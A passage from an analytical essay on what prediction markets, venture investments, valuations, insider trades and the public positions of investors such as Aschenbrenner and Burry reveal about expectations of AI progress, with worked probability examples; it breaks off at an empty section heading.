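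Outsiders pay for this accuracy. To avoid losing money to the employees, the market maker has to charge buyers 34 cents and pay sellers only 26 cents, so an outsider who buys and immediately sells loses 8 cents. If there are more employees, the gap widens and outsiders have more reason to leave, until the employees have hardly anyone left to trade with. An employee who bets on a confidential date also breaches a duty to the employer and takes money from people who could not have known what he knew. He may even be able to delay the release himself, which would give him a financial incentive to do his job badly.

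In October 2025, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado placed a few hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, Scientific American reported. If someone leaked the decision, the leak raised the price and made it a better forecast. Opportunities for trades like this are becoming more common. Polymarket opened more than twice as many political markets in 2025 as in 2024, according to figures in ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). Its traders can use pseudonyms, so a suspicious bet is harder to connect with an employee there than on Kalshi, where accounts have names attached.

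Inside knowledge is most useful for questions that somebody has already settled in private, such as a release date or the winner of a prize. Nobody has such knowledge about whether AGI will exist in 2030. Staff at AI laboratories may have better-informed opinions than other people, but would have to wait years to profit from them.

### Manipulation

People may also trade to change the price, for example because a high price on AGI would help a company raise money. In the logarithmic model, if the other traders have $1 million between them and an average credence of 20%, a manipulator has to buy about 833,000 contracts for $333,000 to hold the price at 40 cents. If the true chance is 20%, he expects to lose half of that. If the other traders have only $50,000, he needs less than $17,000 and expects to lose about $8,300, which could be cheap advertising for a company trying to raise money.

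Evidence on whether manipulation works is mixed. Page and Clemen list three studies in which prices resisted manipulation and one that reported successful manipulation on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run for research. In the model, the price stays at 40 cents as long as the manipulator keeps his contracts and nobody brings in new money. If the contract expires next week, other traders can make a quick profit by selling to him. If it expires in four years, a trader who sells at 40 cents, and is right that the chance is 20%, expects to earn about 7.5% a year. That may be enough to attract her, but if the manipulator had pushed the price only to 25 cents, she would expect less than 2% a year and would do better with a savings account.

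## What a venture investment implies about the chance of success

A venture fund that buys shares in an AI company gets a fraction of whatever the company becomes worth, so it can sensibly invest in a company it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough. A prediction market contract on AGI instead pays $1 if AGI arrives, whether AGI turns out to be worth trillions or very little.

Venture funds raise money from investors such as pension funds and universities, and each fund buys shares in perhaps 20 or 30 young private companies. A fund gets its money back when another firm buys the company or when the company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Investors call either event an exit.

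Most of these investments lose money. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports an analysis by Correlation Ventures of more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013, in which 65% returned less than the investors had put in. A few investments make up for the losses. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and its stake was worth over $4 billion by the time it sold in 2005, or 320 times the cost, according to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf). A fund with that return could have lost everything on 300 other investments of the same size and still made a profit.

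Recent figures for very large first investments are just as lopsided. Pipeline Road (2026) summarises a Crunchbase News analysis of roughly 200 companies that raised $100 million or more in their first financing round over the last 15 years. Only 20% had exited. About 1% of all the companies, or one in 20 of those that had exited, had earned their first investors the tenfold return that venture funds look for. Some of the companies that had not exited may still succeed.

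### The break-even probability of an investment

Let C be the cost of the shares, r the yearly return the fund requires, T the number of years until the exit, s the fund's share of the company at that point and V the company's value. Suppose that the company either exits at V, with probability p, or becomes worthless. The fund expects to receive psV, and it needs C(1 + r)^T to earn its required return. The investment is therefore worthwhile when

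p ≥ C(1 + r)^T / (sV).

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in a company, expects to own 5% of it at exit, and wants a return of 25% a year for eight years. Since 1.25^8 is 5.96, the fund needs to get back $59.6 million on average.

| Company's value at exit | Fund's 5% share | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | none is high enough |
| $3 billion | $150 million | 40% |
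| $10 billion | $500 million | 12% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 1.2% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 0.12% |

An onlooker who knows all the terms still can't tell which row the fund has in mind. Multiplying both sides of the formula by V shows that the investment implies only that pV is at least $1.19 billion. If the company could exit at many different values, their probability-weighted average must be at least $1.19 billion. A fund that sees a 12% chance of a $10 billion company and one that sees a 1.2% chance of a $100 billion company will accept the same deal.

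The result also depends on r, which funds don't usually publish deal by deal. If r is 15% a year, the break-even probability of a $10 billion exit falls from 12% to 6%, and if r is 35%, it rises to 22%. The right figure for r is the average return on equally risky investments. Some investors aim for 25% or more on each deal because they know many will fail. Using that target as r counts the failures twice and makes the break-even probability too high.

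A fund usually owns a smaller fraction of a company at exit than it first bought, because the company issues new shares to later investors. Anthropic is an extreme case. *Anthropic stock*, a record of the company's financings from the private-share marketplace Forge Global, lists a valuation of $4.55 billion in May 2023 and $965 billion in May 2026. The valuation rose 212-fold, but the share price rose only 52-fold, from $11.23 to $589.01, because there were about four times as many shares. Someone who owned 1% in 2023 and bought no more would have owned about 0.25% three years later. An investor in 2023 who wanted an expected return of 25% a year still needed only a 3.7% chance that the share price would reach $589 (1.25³ / 52.4), even if the shares would otherwise become worthless.

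Low probabilities like these also make a fund's results hard to interpret. Suppose a fund makes 30 investments of $10 million on the terms above, its probability estimates are exactly right, and the companies succeed or fail independently. If each has a 12% chance of a $10 billion exit, the fund will almost certainly have at least one success. If each has a 1.2% chance of a $100 billion exit, the fund has a 70% chance of losing everything, although its expected return is the same.

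### Investing in stages

Funds rarely have to risk all their money at once. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that a new technology's potential is virtually impossible to know without making a series of investments and learning from each. The first investment partly pays for information about whether to make the second.

Suppose the fund splits its $10 million. It pays $2 million now and secures the right to pay the other $8 million in two years, still for 5% of the company at exit in total. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the early results will be good enough to continue. If they are not, it stops and loses $2 million. In year-eight money, its expected cost is

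$2m × 1.25^8 + 0.25 × $8m × 1.25^6 = $19.6 million.

A $10 billion exit would bring the fund $500 million, and dividing by that amount gives a break-even probability of 3.9%. If the fund had paid everything at the start, the break-even probability would have been 12%. Someone who heard that the fund had "committed $10 million" and used the simple formula would therefore overestimate the credence it needed by a factor of three.

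The saving is this large only because the fund agreed the price of its second investment in advance. Without that agreement, a company with good early results would charge more for its shares. A right to invest later at the market price is worth less, though it may still be valuable if other investors are competing to invest.

Anthropic's largest backers have also committed their money in stages. By the time Anthropic filed for its IPO in October 2026, Amazon had invested $13 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. It had an option to invest another $20 billion and had agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reached targets for computing capacity. Amazon had therefore invested only $13 billion of a possible $48 billion. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to the contracts described in Rijo's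 (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't work out how likely Google thought Anthropic was to meet them.

### Why a valuation is not a forecast

News reports of a financing usually give the company's valuation, which is the price of a newly issued share multiplied by the total number of shares. If the fund in the example paid its $10 million for 10% of the company, the reported valuation would be $100 million. If later share issues reduced that stake to 5%, the fund would need to expect an average exit value of at least $1.19 billion, and it might think the most likely value is zero.

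A valuation can also overstate what a company is worth today, because it treats all shares as equally valuable. Investors in later rounds often buy preferred shares, which carry rights that founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold, these investors get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

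Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, so the headline valuation is $1 billion. The company will soon be sold for either $1 billion or $200 million, with equal probability. If it sells for $1 billion, the investor's 10% is worth $100 million. If it sells for $200 million, his share would be worth $20 million, so he uses his liquidation preference to take $100 million instead. He breaks even either way, so he can reasonably pay this price without expecting any growth. But the company is worth only $600 million on average, so the headline valuation is 67% too high. The ordinary shareholders own the other 90% and can expect $500 million, a little over half of the $900 million that the headline valuation implies.

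In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied this reasoning to 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and modelled what each class would receive at different exit values. They then worked out what the whole company must be worth for the newest investors to have paid a fair price. Reported valuations averaged 48% above this fair value, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double it.

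Some of these companies had given their newest investors much stronger rights than a simple preference. In an earlier version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% had guaranteed those investors a return in an IPO, 24% had let them veto an IPO at a lower price, and 32% had promised to repay them before all other investors. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. According to Poets&Quants (2020), ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average in the published version.

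These estimates depend on the model, but one case allows a rough check. Investors had valued the payments company Square at $6 billion, while the model's estimate was $2.2 billion. When Square went public in 2015, its value before the offering was $2.66 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2017), the business school where Strebulaev teaches. The model's estimate was much closer, but a single company can't show how accurate the model is in general.

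Anthropic's financing of May 2026 had milder terms. Forge Global lists a liquidation preference equal to the original investment, with all the rounds it covers ranking equally. Its table has no column for IPO guarantees or vetoes. If another firm had bought Anthropic for $300 billion soon afterwards, and there were no debts to repay, the investors who had paid $589.01 a share would have recovered their full $59.5 billion because of the preference. Those who had paid up to $259.14 in February would also have recovered their full investment, and the remaining shareholders would have received about $148 a share. If the new investors had thought this sale 20% likely and a value of $965 billion 80% likely, the company would have been worth $832 billion on average, so the headline valuation would have been 16% too high.

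Most of the shares in that financing sold for far less than $589.01, the price behind the $965 billion valuation. According to Forge Global, investors bought 101 million shares at that price for $59.5 billion, and another 163 million at $20.93 or $50.48 for a total of $5.5 billion. The cheaper shares presumably came from agreements made years earlier, when Anthropic was worth much less. The average price across the whole financing was $246 a share, less than half the price used for the valuation.

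Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, a price that is not comparable with its earlier share prices. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) compared the May valuation of $965 billion with a new one of about $1.5 trillion, a rise of 55%. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculated that $83 a share valued the company at $1.10 trillion counting only the shares outstanding, and at $1.51 trillion counting all those Anthropic might still have to issue as well. The $1.10 trillion figure is only 14% above the May valuation. The $1.51 trillion figure is probably the fairer comparison, since venture valuations normally include promised shares, but part of either increase is cash from the new shareholders.

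The first public trade was at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was 34% above the IPO price set the night before. Anyone who had treated the IPO valuation as the market's forecast would have had to raise that forecast by a third when trading opened, with hardly any news about AI to explain the change.

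Buyers can also invest for reasons that have little to do with the share price. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, bought $1 billion of shares alongside the IPO and is due about $125 billion in rent over five years. If Broadcom keeps 10% of the rent as profit, it would earn $12.5 billion. Even if the shares became worthless, buying them would pay for itself if it raised Broadcom's chance of earning that profit by at least eight percentage points. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that Broadcom is optimistic about Anthropic's shares, though it may well be.

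### How well venture investors predict

If venture investors can tell good companies from bad ones, their decisions are useful evidence even without stated probabilities. Kerr and colleagues had unusual records from one successful venture firm, which had scored its deals when it invested. The scores were unrelated to how the investments ended, so the firm could not tell future successes from failures among the companies it had chosen.

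But the firm may have been better at choosing companies than at ranking the ones it chose. According to Lyonnet and Stern (2025), the average venture firm considers 200 start-ups and invests in four. It rated all four highly, so their scores differ little. Suppose that scores and outcomes for all 200 follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the firm funds the top 2%, the correlation among the funded companies will be only about 0.1, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

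Scott, Shu and Lubynsky reached the more favourable conclusion that groups of experts could collectively predict whether ventures would be commercially viable, even without specialist scientific or industry knowledge. Several people's combined judgement is usually more accurate than one person's because some of their errors cancel out. But a viable business can be a poor investment if everyone recognises its promise and the shares are expensive.

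Comparing venture firms shows more directly how strong the evidence from their choices is. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests how well people and language models predict which founders will succeed. In the market as a whole, 1.9% of picks succeed, compared with 3.2% for Y Combinator, a well-known programme for new start-ups, and 5.5% for leading venture firms. Dividing the odds of success for each of these two by the market's odds gives likelihood ratios of about 1.7 and 3.

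Someone who gave a start-up a 10% chance of success should therefore raise that estimate to 25% on learning that a leading firm had invested, provided the 10% didn't already reflect what attracted the firm. Even so, about 94% of the leading firms' picks failed by the benchmark's standard.

Most of the nine language models that Chen and colleagues tested did better than the human investors. DeepSeek-V3's picks succeeded more than six times as often as the market's. GPT-4o scored best on a measure that also gives credit for finding a larger share of the successful founders. Much newer models are now available, and the comparison has other weaknesses. A model can improve its success rate by picking only the few most obvious candidates, and it doesn't have to persuade those founders to accept an investment. Its training data may also include what became of them. The researchers anonymized the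 9,000 founder profiles, which cut the risk of identification by more than 90% but didn't eliminate it.

Some venture firms keep succeeding. A firm with one more IPO among its first five investments than its peers goes on to have an IPO rate about 7% higher (about 21.4% if its peers' rate is 20%), even among investments in the same industry, region, stage and year. The advantage lasts for at least the next 50 investments but shrinks over time. Without adjusting for these factors, it looks about twice as large, because some firms happened to specialise in places and industries that did well.

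Even the remaining advantage need not come from better forecasts. Suppose two funds can both tell start-ups with a 6% chance of success from those with a 2% chance. Founders of the better start-ups have several offers and choose the more famous fund, which leaves the other fund with the 2% group. The famous fund will succeed three times as often, as in VCBench, although both funds forecast equally well. After it invests, its money and reputation may also raise companies' chances by helping them recruit staff and find customers. A fading advantage would be consistent with early luck having given a fund access to better start-ups for a while, but the advantage could also fade because the partners who made the best decisions left.

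A famous fund's investment is a good sign for a start-up whether the fund chose the company or the company chose the fund. The distinction matters a great deal, however, in deciding whether to trust the fund's partners when they predict AGI. If a fund succeeds because founders like its name, its success does not show that its partners are especially good at predicting technology.

### Shares and prediction contracts compared

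A contract that paid $1 if the company in the example reached $10 billion within eight years would separate the probability of success from the size of the payoff. A fund that saw a 12% chance of a $10 billion exit would value the contract at 12 cents, before any discount for the wait. A fund that saw a 1.2% chance of a $100 billion exit and expected nothing otherwise would value it at 1.2 cents. Both funds would buy the same shares on the same terms, but if the contract traded at 5 cents, the first would buy it and the second would sell it.

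| | Venture investment | Prediction market contract |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | A share of the company's value, with no upper limit | A fixed $1 |
| Settlement | At an exit, with no fixed date | When the named event happens or the deadline passes |
| Betting against | Rarely possible while the company is private | Anyone can buy "no" |
| Record | Returns, usually without any stated probabilities | Prices that anyone can compare with outcomes |

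Contracts also specify the event being forecast, whereas the same investment can reflect very different forecasts. A fund with a 12% credence in a $10 billion exit might be certain that AGI will arrive within eight years but give this company only a 12% chance of beating its rivals. Another fund with the same credence might think AGI impossible and expect the company to sell useful office software.

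Investors wait a long time to learn whether they were right. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which covers 2,906 funds, found that only about a third of those started in 2021 had begun to return money to their investors. A company's last valuation can be years out of date until it raises money again. In PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, start-ups that had last raised money in 2023 were trading at an average discount of 19.4% two years later. Outside the top tier of start-ups, PitchBook attributes such gaps mostly to stale valuations rather than overpricing.

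Private companies' valuations are also higher because pessimists can't bet against them. In the earlier example, two equally rich traders with credences of 80% and 40% produced a prediction market price of 60 cents. Suppose they are instead considering shares in a private company that will be worth $1 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The optimist would buy at any valuation up to $800 million, and the pessimist could only decline to buy. If several optimists compete for the shares, the valuation will end up near $800 million, however many pessimists there are.

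Both differences showed in the weeks before Anthropic's IPO. When its third-quarter revenue was reported, its last private valuation was still the $965 billion from May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's commentary on the IPO documents, says the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. Gary Marcus insisted that Anthropic had no chance of meeting its own projections. Zvi was willing to bet against him, but only at very good odds, since he could put the same money into Anthropic's shares. Someone else quoted in the commentary had already bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold in 2026. He had expected to lose, but after the news he put his chance of winning at about 30%, a forecast that anyone can score at the end of the year.

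## Why investors publicise their positions

An investor in AI companies can keep her positions private, disclose them, or try to persuade people that she is right. A position puts her money at risk, so it places a bound on what she expects, as it did for the venture fund. Onlookers can use that bound only if they know about the position. When disclosure is voluntary, an investor with ten winning positions and ten losing ones can choose to disclose only the winners.

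Compulsory disclosure removes that choice but is incomplete. US managers with at least $100 million in listed shares must report their holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form covers US-listed shares and options, but not private companies, most shares listed only abroad, or short sales, which make money if a share's price falls.

An investor who argues for her position in public can give onlookers facts they did not have, which they can check even if they distrust her. But she also has a reason to exaggerate. If she owns $100 million of a company's shares and her argument raises their price by 5%, she gains $5 million.

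### Owners who keep their shares

Hayne Leland and David Pyle showed in 1977 how an owner can signal confidence by keeping her shares. In their model, a founder wants to sell part of her company to outside investors, who know less than she does about what it is worth. Keeping a large share is risky because it leaves her wealth dependent on one company, so she will do it only if she thinks the shares are valuable.

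Let v be the company's expected value, a the fraction she keeps and M(a) the value that buyers infer from that fraction. Suppose the risk of keeping it costs her ca². She ends up with

(1 − a)M(a) + av − ca².

She chooses a to maximise this, and in equilibrium buyers infer the right value, so M(a) = v. Setting the derivative to zero then gives (1 − a)M′(a) = 2ca, and integrating gives

M(a) = M(0) + 2c[−ln(1 − a) − a].

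The table assumes that c is $10 million and that the worst company is worth $10 million.

| Fraction kept | Value buyers infer | Cost of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10.5 million | $0.4 million |
| 50% | $13.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $26.2 million | $6.4 million |

A founder whose company is worth $13.9 million ends up with $11.4 million if she keeps half. If she kept 80% to make the company look worth $26.2 million, she would get a better price for the shares she sold but end up with only $9.9 million. Buyers can therefore trust the share she keeps as a signal of the company's value.

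Keeping shares is evidence of the owner's expectations only if the owner is free to sell. Up to 303 million Anthropic shares could become eligible for sale on 15 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. Holders who couldn't sell those shares before then revealed nothing about their expectations by keeping them. Founders may also keep shares to stay in control or to postpone tax.

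Selling is even harder to interpret. Suppose an employee has all her wealth in her company's shares, and thinks they have a 60% chance of tripling and a 40% chance of becoming worthless. She expects them to gain 80% on average, but if she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, she should keep only 40% of it in the shares (0.6 = 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3) and sell the rest.

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. The unused third may reflect employees' confidence in the company, but some may have wanted to delay tax or expected another chance to sell. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, sold six million shares, less than 1% of his holding, between June and October 2025 under a plan he had adopted in March. Because he had arranged the sales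 in advance, they are not evidence of what he thought in October.

Studies of US company insiders (executives, directors and large shareholders) find the same difference. Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee (2001) found that insiders' purchases from 1975 to 1995 predicted higher returns, mainly at smaller companies, while their sales appeared to predict nothing. Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser (2003) estimated that insiders' purchases beat comparable investments by more than 6% a year, and found no significant abnormal return on their sales. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski (2012) separated out insiders who traded in the same month year after year. Those routine trades did not predict returns, but a portfolio based on the remaining trades earned an abnormal return of 0.82% a month.

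Insiders sell for many reasons but have few reasons to buy more of a company that already pays their salary. Suppose 4% of executives buy when they have good news and 2% when they have bad news. A purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of good news. Suppose also that 40% sell every year to diversify or pay tax, and that this rises to 44% with bad news and 42% with good news. A sale then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in favour of bad news. Since purchases predicted returns mainly at smaller companies, even a purchase may be weak evidence at a company as large as Nvidia.

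### Profiting from being believed

Outside investors can also gain from publicity. In November 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness, sent his investors a 167-page letter that soon spread online. Shares in SharonAI, a little-known company that rents out computing power, then rose by more than 50%, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*.

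At the end of September, the fund owned 8.07 million of those shares, worth about $441 million. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* reports that the price fell 58% in October and another 11% in early to mid-November. If the fund still held them all and the rise began from about that level, the letter's circulation added roughly $80 million to their value. The fund could not easily have collected that gain, because it owned over a fifth of the company's class A shares and selling quickly would have pushed the price back down.

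Fund managers also want clients. On 24 July 2026, days before the fund nearly collapsed, Aschenbrenner invited investors to send more money and called it "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). He may well have believed this, but wanting clients' money gave him a reason to write it even if he didn't.

If a price moves after an investor speaks, traders may have learned something true or may just have followed him. A lasting change is better evidence that they learned something. Joshua Mitts (2020) studied 1,720 pseudonymous online attacks on medium-sized and large US companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply. He estimated the mispricing at more than $20 billion. Unusual options trading suggested that some of the attackers had profited from the temporary fall.

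Other short sellers have published sound research. Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian (2016) found that short sellers with little capital could correct an inflated price by revealing credible evidence, which persuaded existing shareholders to sell. Patrick Luo studied hedge-fund managers who recommended shares at investment conferences. Their funds tended to sell those shares afterwards, even though the shares continued to beat the market for some months. A manager can therefore be right about a company and still use the publicity to sell.

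A forecast that people believe can also help bring about the event it predicts. Suppose a data-centre company needs $1 billion to finish its sites, and has a 60% chance of success with the money and a 10% chance without it. If an admired investor says 60% and people believe him, they provide the money and his forecast is accurate. If he says 10%, they keep their money, and that forecast is accurate too. Staff and customers may respond similarly. An investor can also help a company directly. According to Hindustan Times, Aschenbrenner's fund brokered the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker.

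Enthusiasm can't make an impossible technology work, though, and it can hurt the investor who creates it. If memory-chip makers believe his forecast and build more factories, AI companies will get cheaper memory and may progress faster, but his shares in the chip makers will lose value.

### Investors who copy one another

When several well-known investors back the same company, they may have copied one another, so their investments may not be independent evidence that the company is good. Suppose a start-up is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor's research is right 70% of the time. Investors decide in turn, see what earlier investors did, and invest if the start-up seems more likely to be good than bad. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own research.

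When the first two invest, onlookers can infer that both got favourable results. The third should now invest even if her own research is unfavourable, because two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable result. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after her. Ten investments then reflect only two pieces of research, with a combined likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4.

| What the onlooker sees | Chance that the start-up is good |
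|---|---|
| One investment | 70% |
| Ten investments in sequence | 84% |
| Ten independent investments | 99.98% |

If the other nine had copied the first without doing any research, the chance would still be 70%. A bad start-up would get favourable results from the first two investors 9% of the time, and the rest would follow them.

Aschenbrenner's success probably encouraged other investors to copy him. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article on what financiers call the "Leopold trade", which means buying shares in data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies. If other investors bought those shares because he had, their purchases were not separate evidence that he was right. Positions held by many investors can also fall together, as they did in July 2026. The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’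 stock holdings* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Asia-focused funds that both buy shares and sell them short had lost 18.6% on average by 28 July.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his fund

Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI until April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Patel interviewed him the day it was released, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and introduced him as someone launching an investment firm. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The essay's forecast seems sincere, but it also advertised his fund.

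Leopold Aschenbrenner has put nearly all of his wealth into his fund, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tähtisijoittaja Leopold Aschenbrenner loi menestyvän AGI-rahaston* (July 2026). When he left OpenAI, he also gave up options worth almost $1 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By Leland and Pyle's reasoning, these choices are good evidence that he believes what he writes. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, so he is close to the industry but also has a personal interest in one of its main companies.

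*65 Prozent Verlust* reports that the fund shrank from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion in November 2026, with roughly half of the remaining money in Anthropic. The total is approximate because many AI shares fell in October and November. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* lists the nine positions in the fund's 13F filing for 30 September, worth $1.58 billion.

| Position | Type | Reported value |
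|---|---|---|
| SharonAI (computing for rent) | Shares | $440.7 million |
| Bloom Energy (fuel cells for data centres) | Call options | $389.2 million |
| Nebius (cloud computing) | Call options | $332.6 million |
| Sandisk (memory chips) | Call options | $182.7 million |
| Roundhill Memory ETF (memory-chip makers) | Call options | $140.3 million |
| CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi (power and data-centre sites) | Shares | $92.0 million |

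A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The form gives the value of the shares the options cover, which is usually much more than the fund paid for the options, the most it could lose on them. The fund owned $533 million of shares outright, about 5% of $10 billion. Anyone copying Aschenbrenner from the form would have missed his largest position, Anthropic, because the company was still private.

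Aschenbrenner's fund gained 193% after fees in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. Returns are evidence for a forecast only if the fund owned something whose price depended on it, and only to the extent that the forecast differed from what other investors already expected. These gains are good evidence that Aschenbrenner foresaw the demand for memory, power and data centres before most of the market did. But the fund did not need AGI to arrive by 2027 to make money. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner makes the same kind of forecast about computing, competition between great powers, and the difficulty of making AI safe. The fund's returns are evidence almost entirely about the computing forecast.

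The fund then lost 67% in July and had to sell most of its listed shares, which was equally poor evidence against early AGI. At the start of the month, it had $1.60 in shares and $1 in short positions for every dollar of its investors' money, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. If its shares had fallen 30% on average and the ones it had sold short had risen 20%, it would have lost 68 cents of each dollar (1.6 × 30 + 1 × 20). Some actual moves were larger. SK Hynix and Kioxia, another memory-chip maker, fell 55% to 65%, while several software and outsourcing companies that the fund had bet against rose by as much as 50%.

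Despite that loss, the fund was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. This percentage makes the year look better than it was in dollars. The fund had a little over $4 billion at the start of 2026 and almost ten times that by the end of June, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026). A 67% loss on roughly $40 billion is about $27 billion, most of what the fund had made in the first half.

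Grading the essay gives more direct evidence about his forecasting. In mid-2026, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, two open and two too early to grade. It judged his prediction that open-source models would fade to be clearly wrong.

### Burry's bets against AI shares

Michael Burry made his name by betting against US subprime mortgages before the 2008 crash. Quartz's *‘Big Short’ investor Burry bets against Nvidia and Palantir* reports that in November 2025 his firm's filings listed put options on about $187 million of Nvidia shares and $912 million of shares in Palantir, a data-analysis company. Put options give the owner a right to sell shares at a fixed price, so the firm was betting against both companies.

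Burry replied that he had spent $9.2 million on the Palantir options, about 1% of the headline figure. The shares were trading at well over $150, and the options let him sell at $50 in 2027. They cost $1.84 per share and would pay $30 per share if Palantir fell to $20. Assuming they paid nothing otherwise, the break-even probability of that fall was 1.84 / 30, or about 6%, so he could have thought a collapse very unlikely and still bought them. He could also profit from a smaller fall in the share price by reselling the options.

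Burry closed the firm that month and started a newsletter, which now has more than 342,000 subscribers, according to NDTV Profit's *The Man Who Called the 2008 Crash Has Turned Bullish*. If one in twenty paid $300 a year, the newsletter would bring in about $5 million annually whether or not his trades succeeded. He also decides which trades to report to his readers.

Michael Burry wrote in 2026 that "we are within 0-9 months of a significant top", according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Shifts Bearish Bets To Nasdaq, Semiconductor ETF Puts*. On 12 November he doubled his options against the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. Within two weeks he had sold them all and described himself as "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning he was now betting on rising prices. At the end of the month, a reader who knew only about the first position would have thought he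 was still betting on a fall.

His bets against Nvidia also made money. He had argued that much of the demand for its chips came from circular financing, in which suppliers help fund their own customers. He sold half of his Nvidia options at a profit on 20 November, just after the company reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to a record $115.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Locks In Gains on Nvidia, Chipmaker ETF Puts*. Nvidia's shares were falling while it faced regulatory scrutiny and had only an interim chief executive. Burry was right that the price would fall, but his profit doesn't show that he was right about demand. The record sales don't refute him either, because circular financing would also produce high sales for a while.

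An investor can bet against Nvidia without betting against AI progress. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner also expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors. The two men could therefore agree about Nvidia's shares but disagree about when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will arrive.

### Statements that someone could score

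An onlooker needs an event, a date and a probability to score an investor's statement. The table lists some of the two men's forecasts as the press reported them.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: Claude automates 95% of Anthropic's research and development | Needs an agreed measure | November 2027 | None |
| Aschenbrenner: OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $1 trillion in annualised revenue | Clear once "annualised" has a definition | End of 2027 | None |
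| Aschenbrenner: superintelligence arrives | Needs a definition | 2028 | None |
| Aschenbrenner: governments shut down AI completely after a catastrophe | Fairly clear | None | 10% |
| Burry: the market reaches a "significant top" | Needs a minimum fall | Within nine months | None |

The revenue forecast would be the easiest to make precise. It could define the event as Anthropic and OpenAI having combined revenue of at least $83.3 billion in December 2027, which is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and OpenAI's was near $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Their combined revenue would have to grow 7.6-fold by December 2027, or about 16% a month. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, equivalent to 13% a month, but its growth was slowing.

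The return on the fund's Anthropic shares won't show whether this forecast is right. Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions on AI. If it reached $420 billion and investors valued the company at four times that, Anthropic would be worth $1.68 trillion, which is above its IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Someone who bought at the IPO could therefore profit even if revenue was 65% below Aschenbrenner's higher figure.

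Suppose he instead gave the $1 trillion event a 60% chance and a sceptical analyst gave it 5%. If it happened, his Brier score would be 0.16 and the analyst's would be 0.90. If it did not, their scores would be 0.36 and 0.0025 respectively, regardless of how Anthropic's share price had moved in the meantime.

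## What AI spending and asset prices say about expected progress

Companies that build AI risk far more money than the investors who bet on them. These companies have to order computing power a year or two before they can use it, so the size of an order should depend on what they expect to happen.

### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's orders

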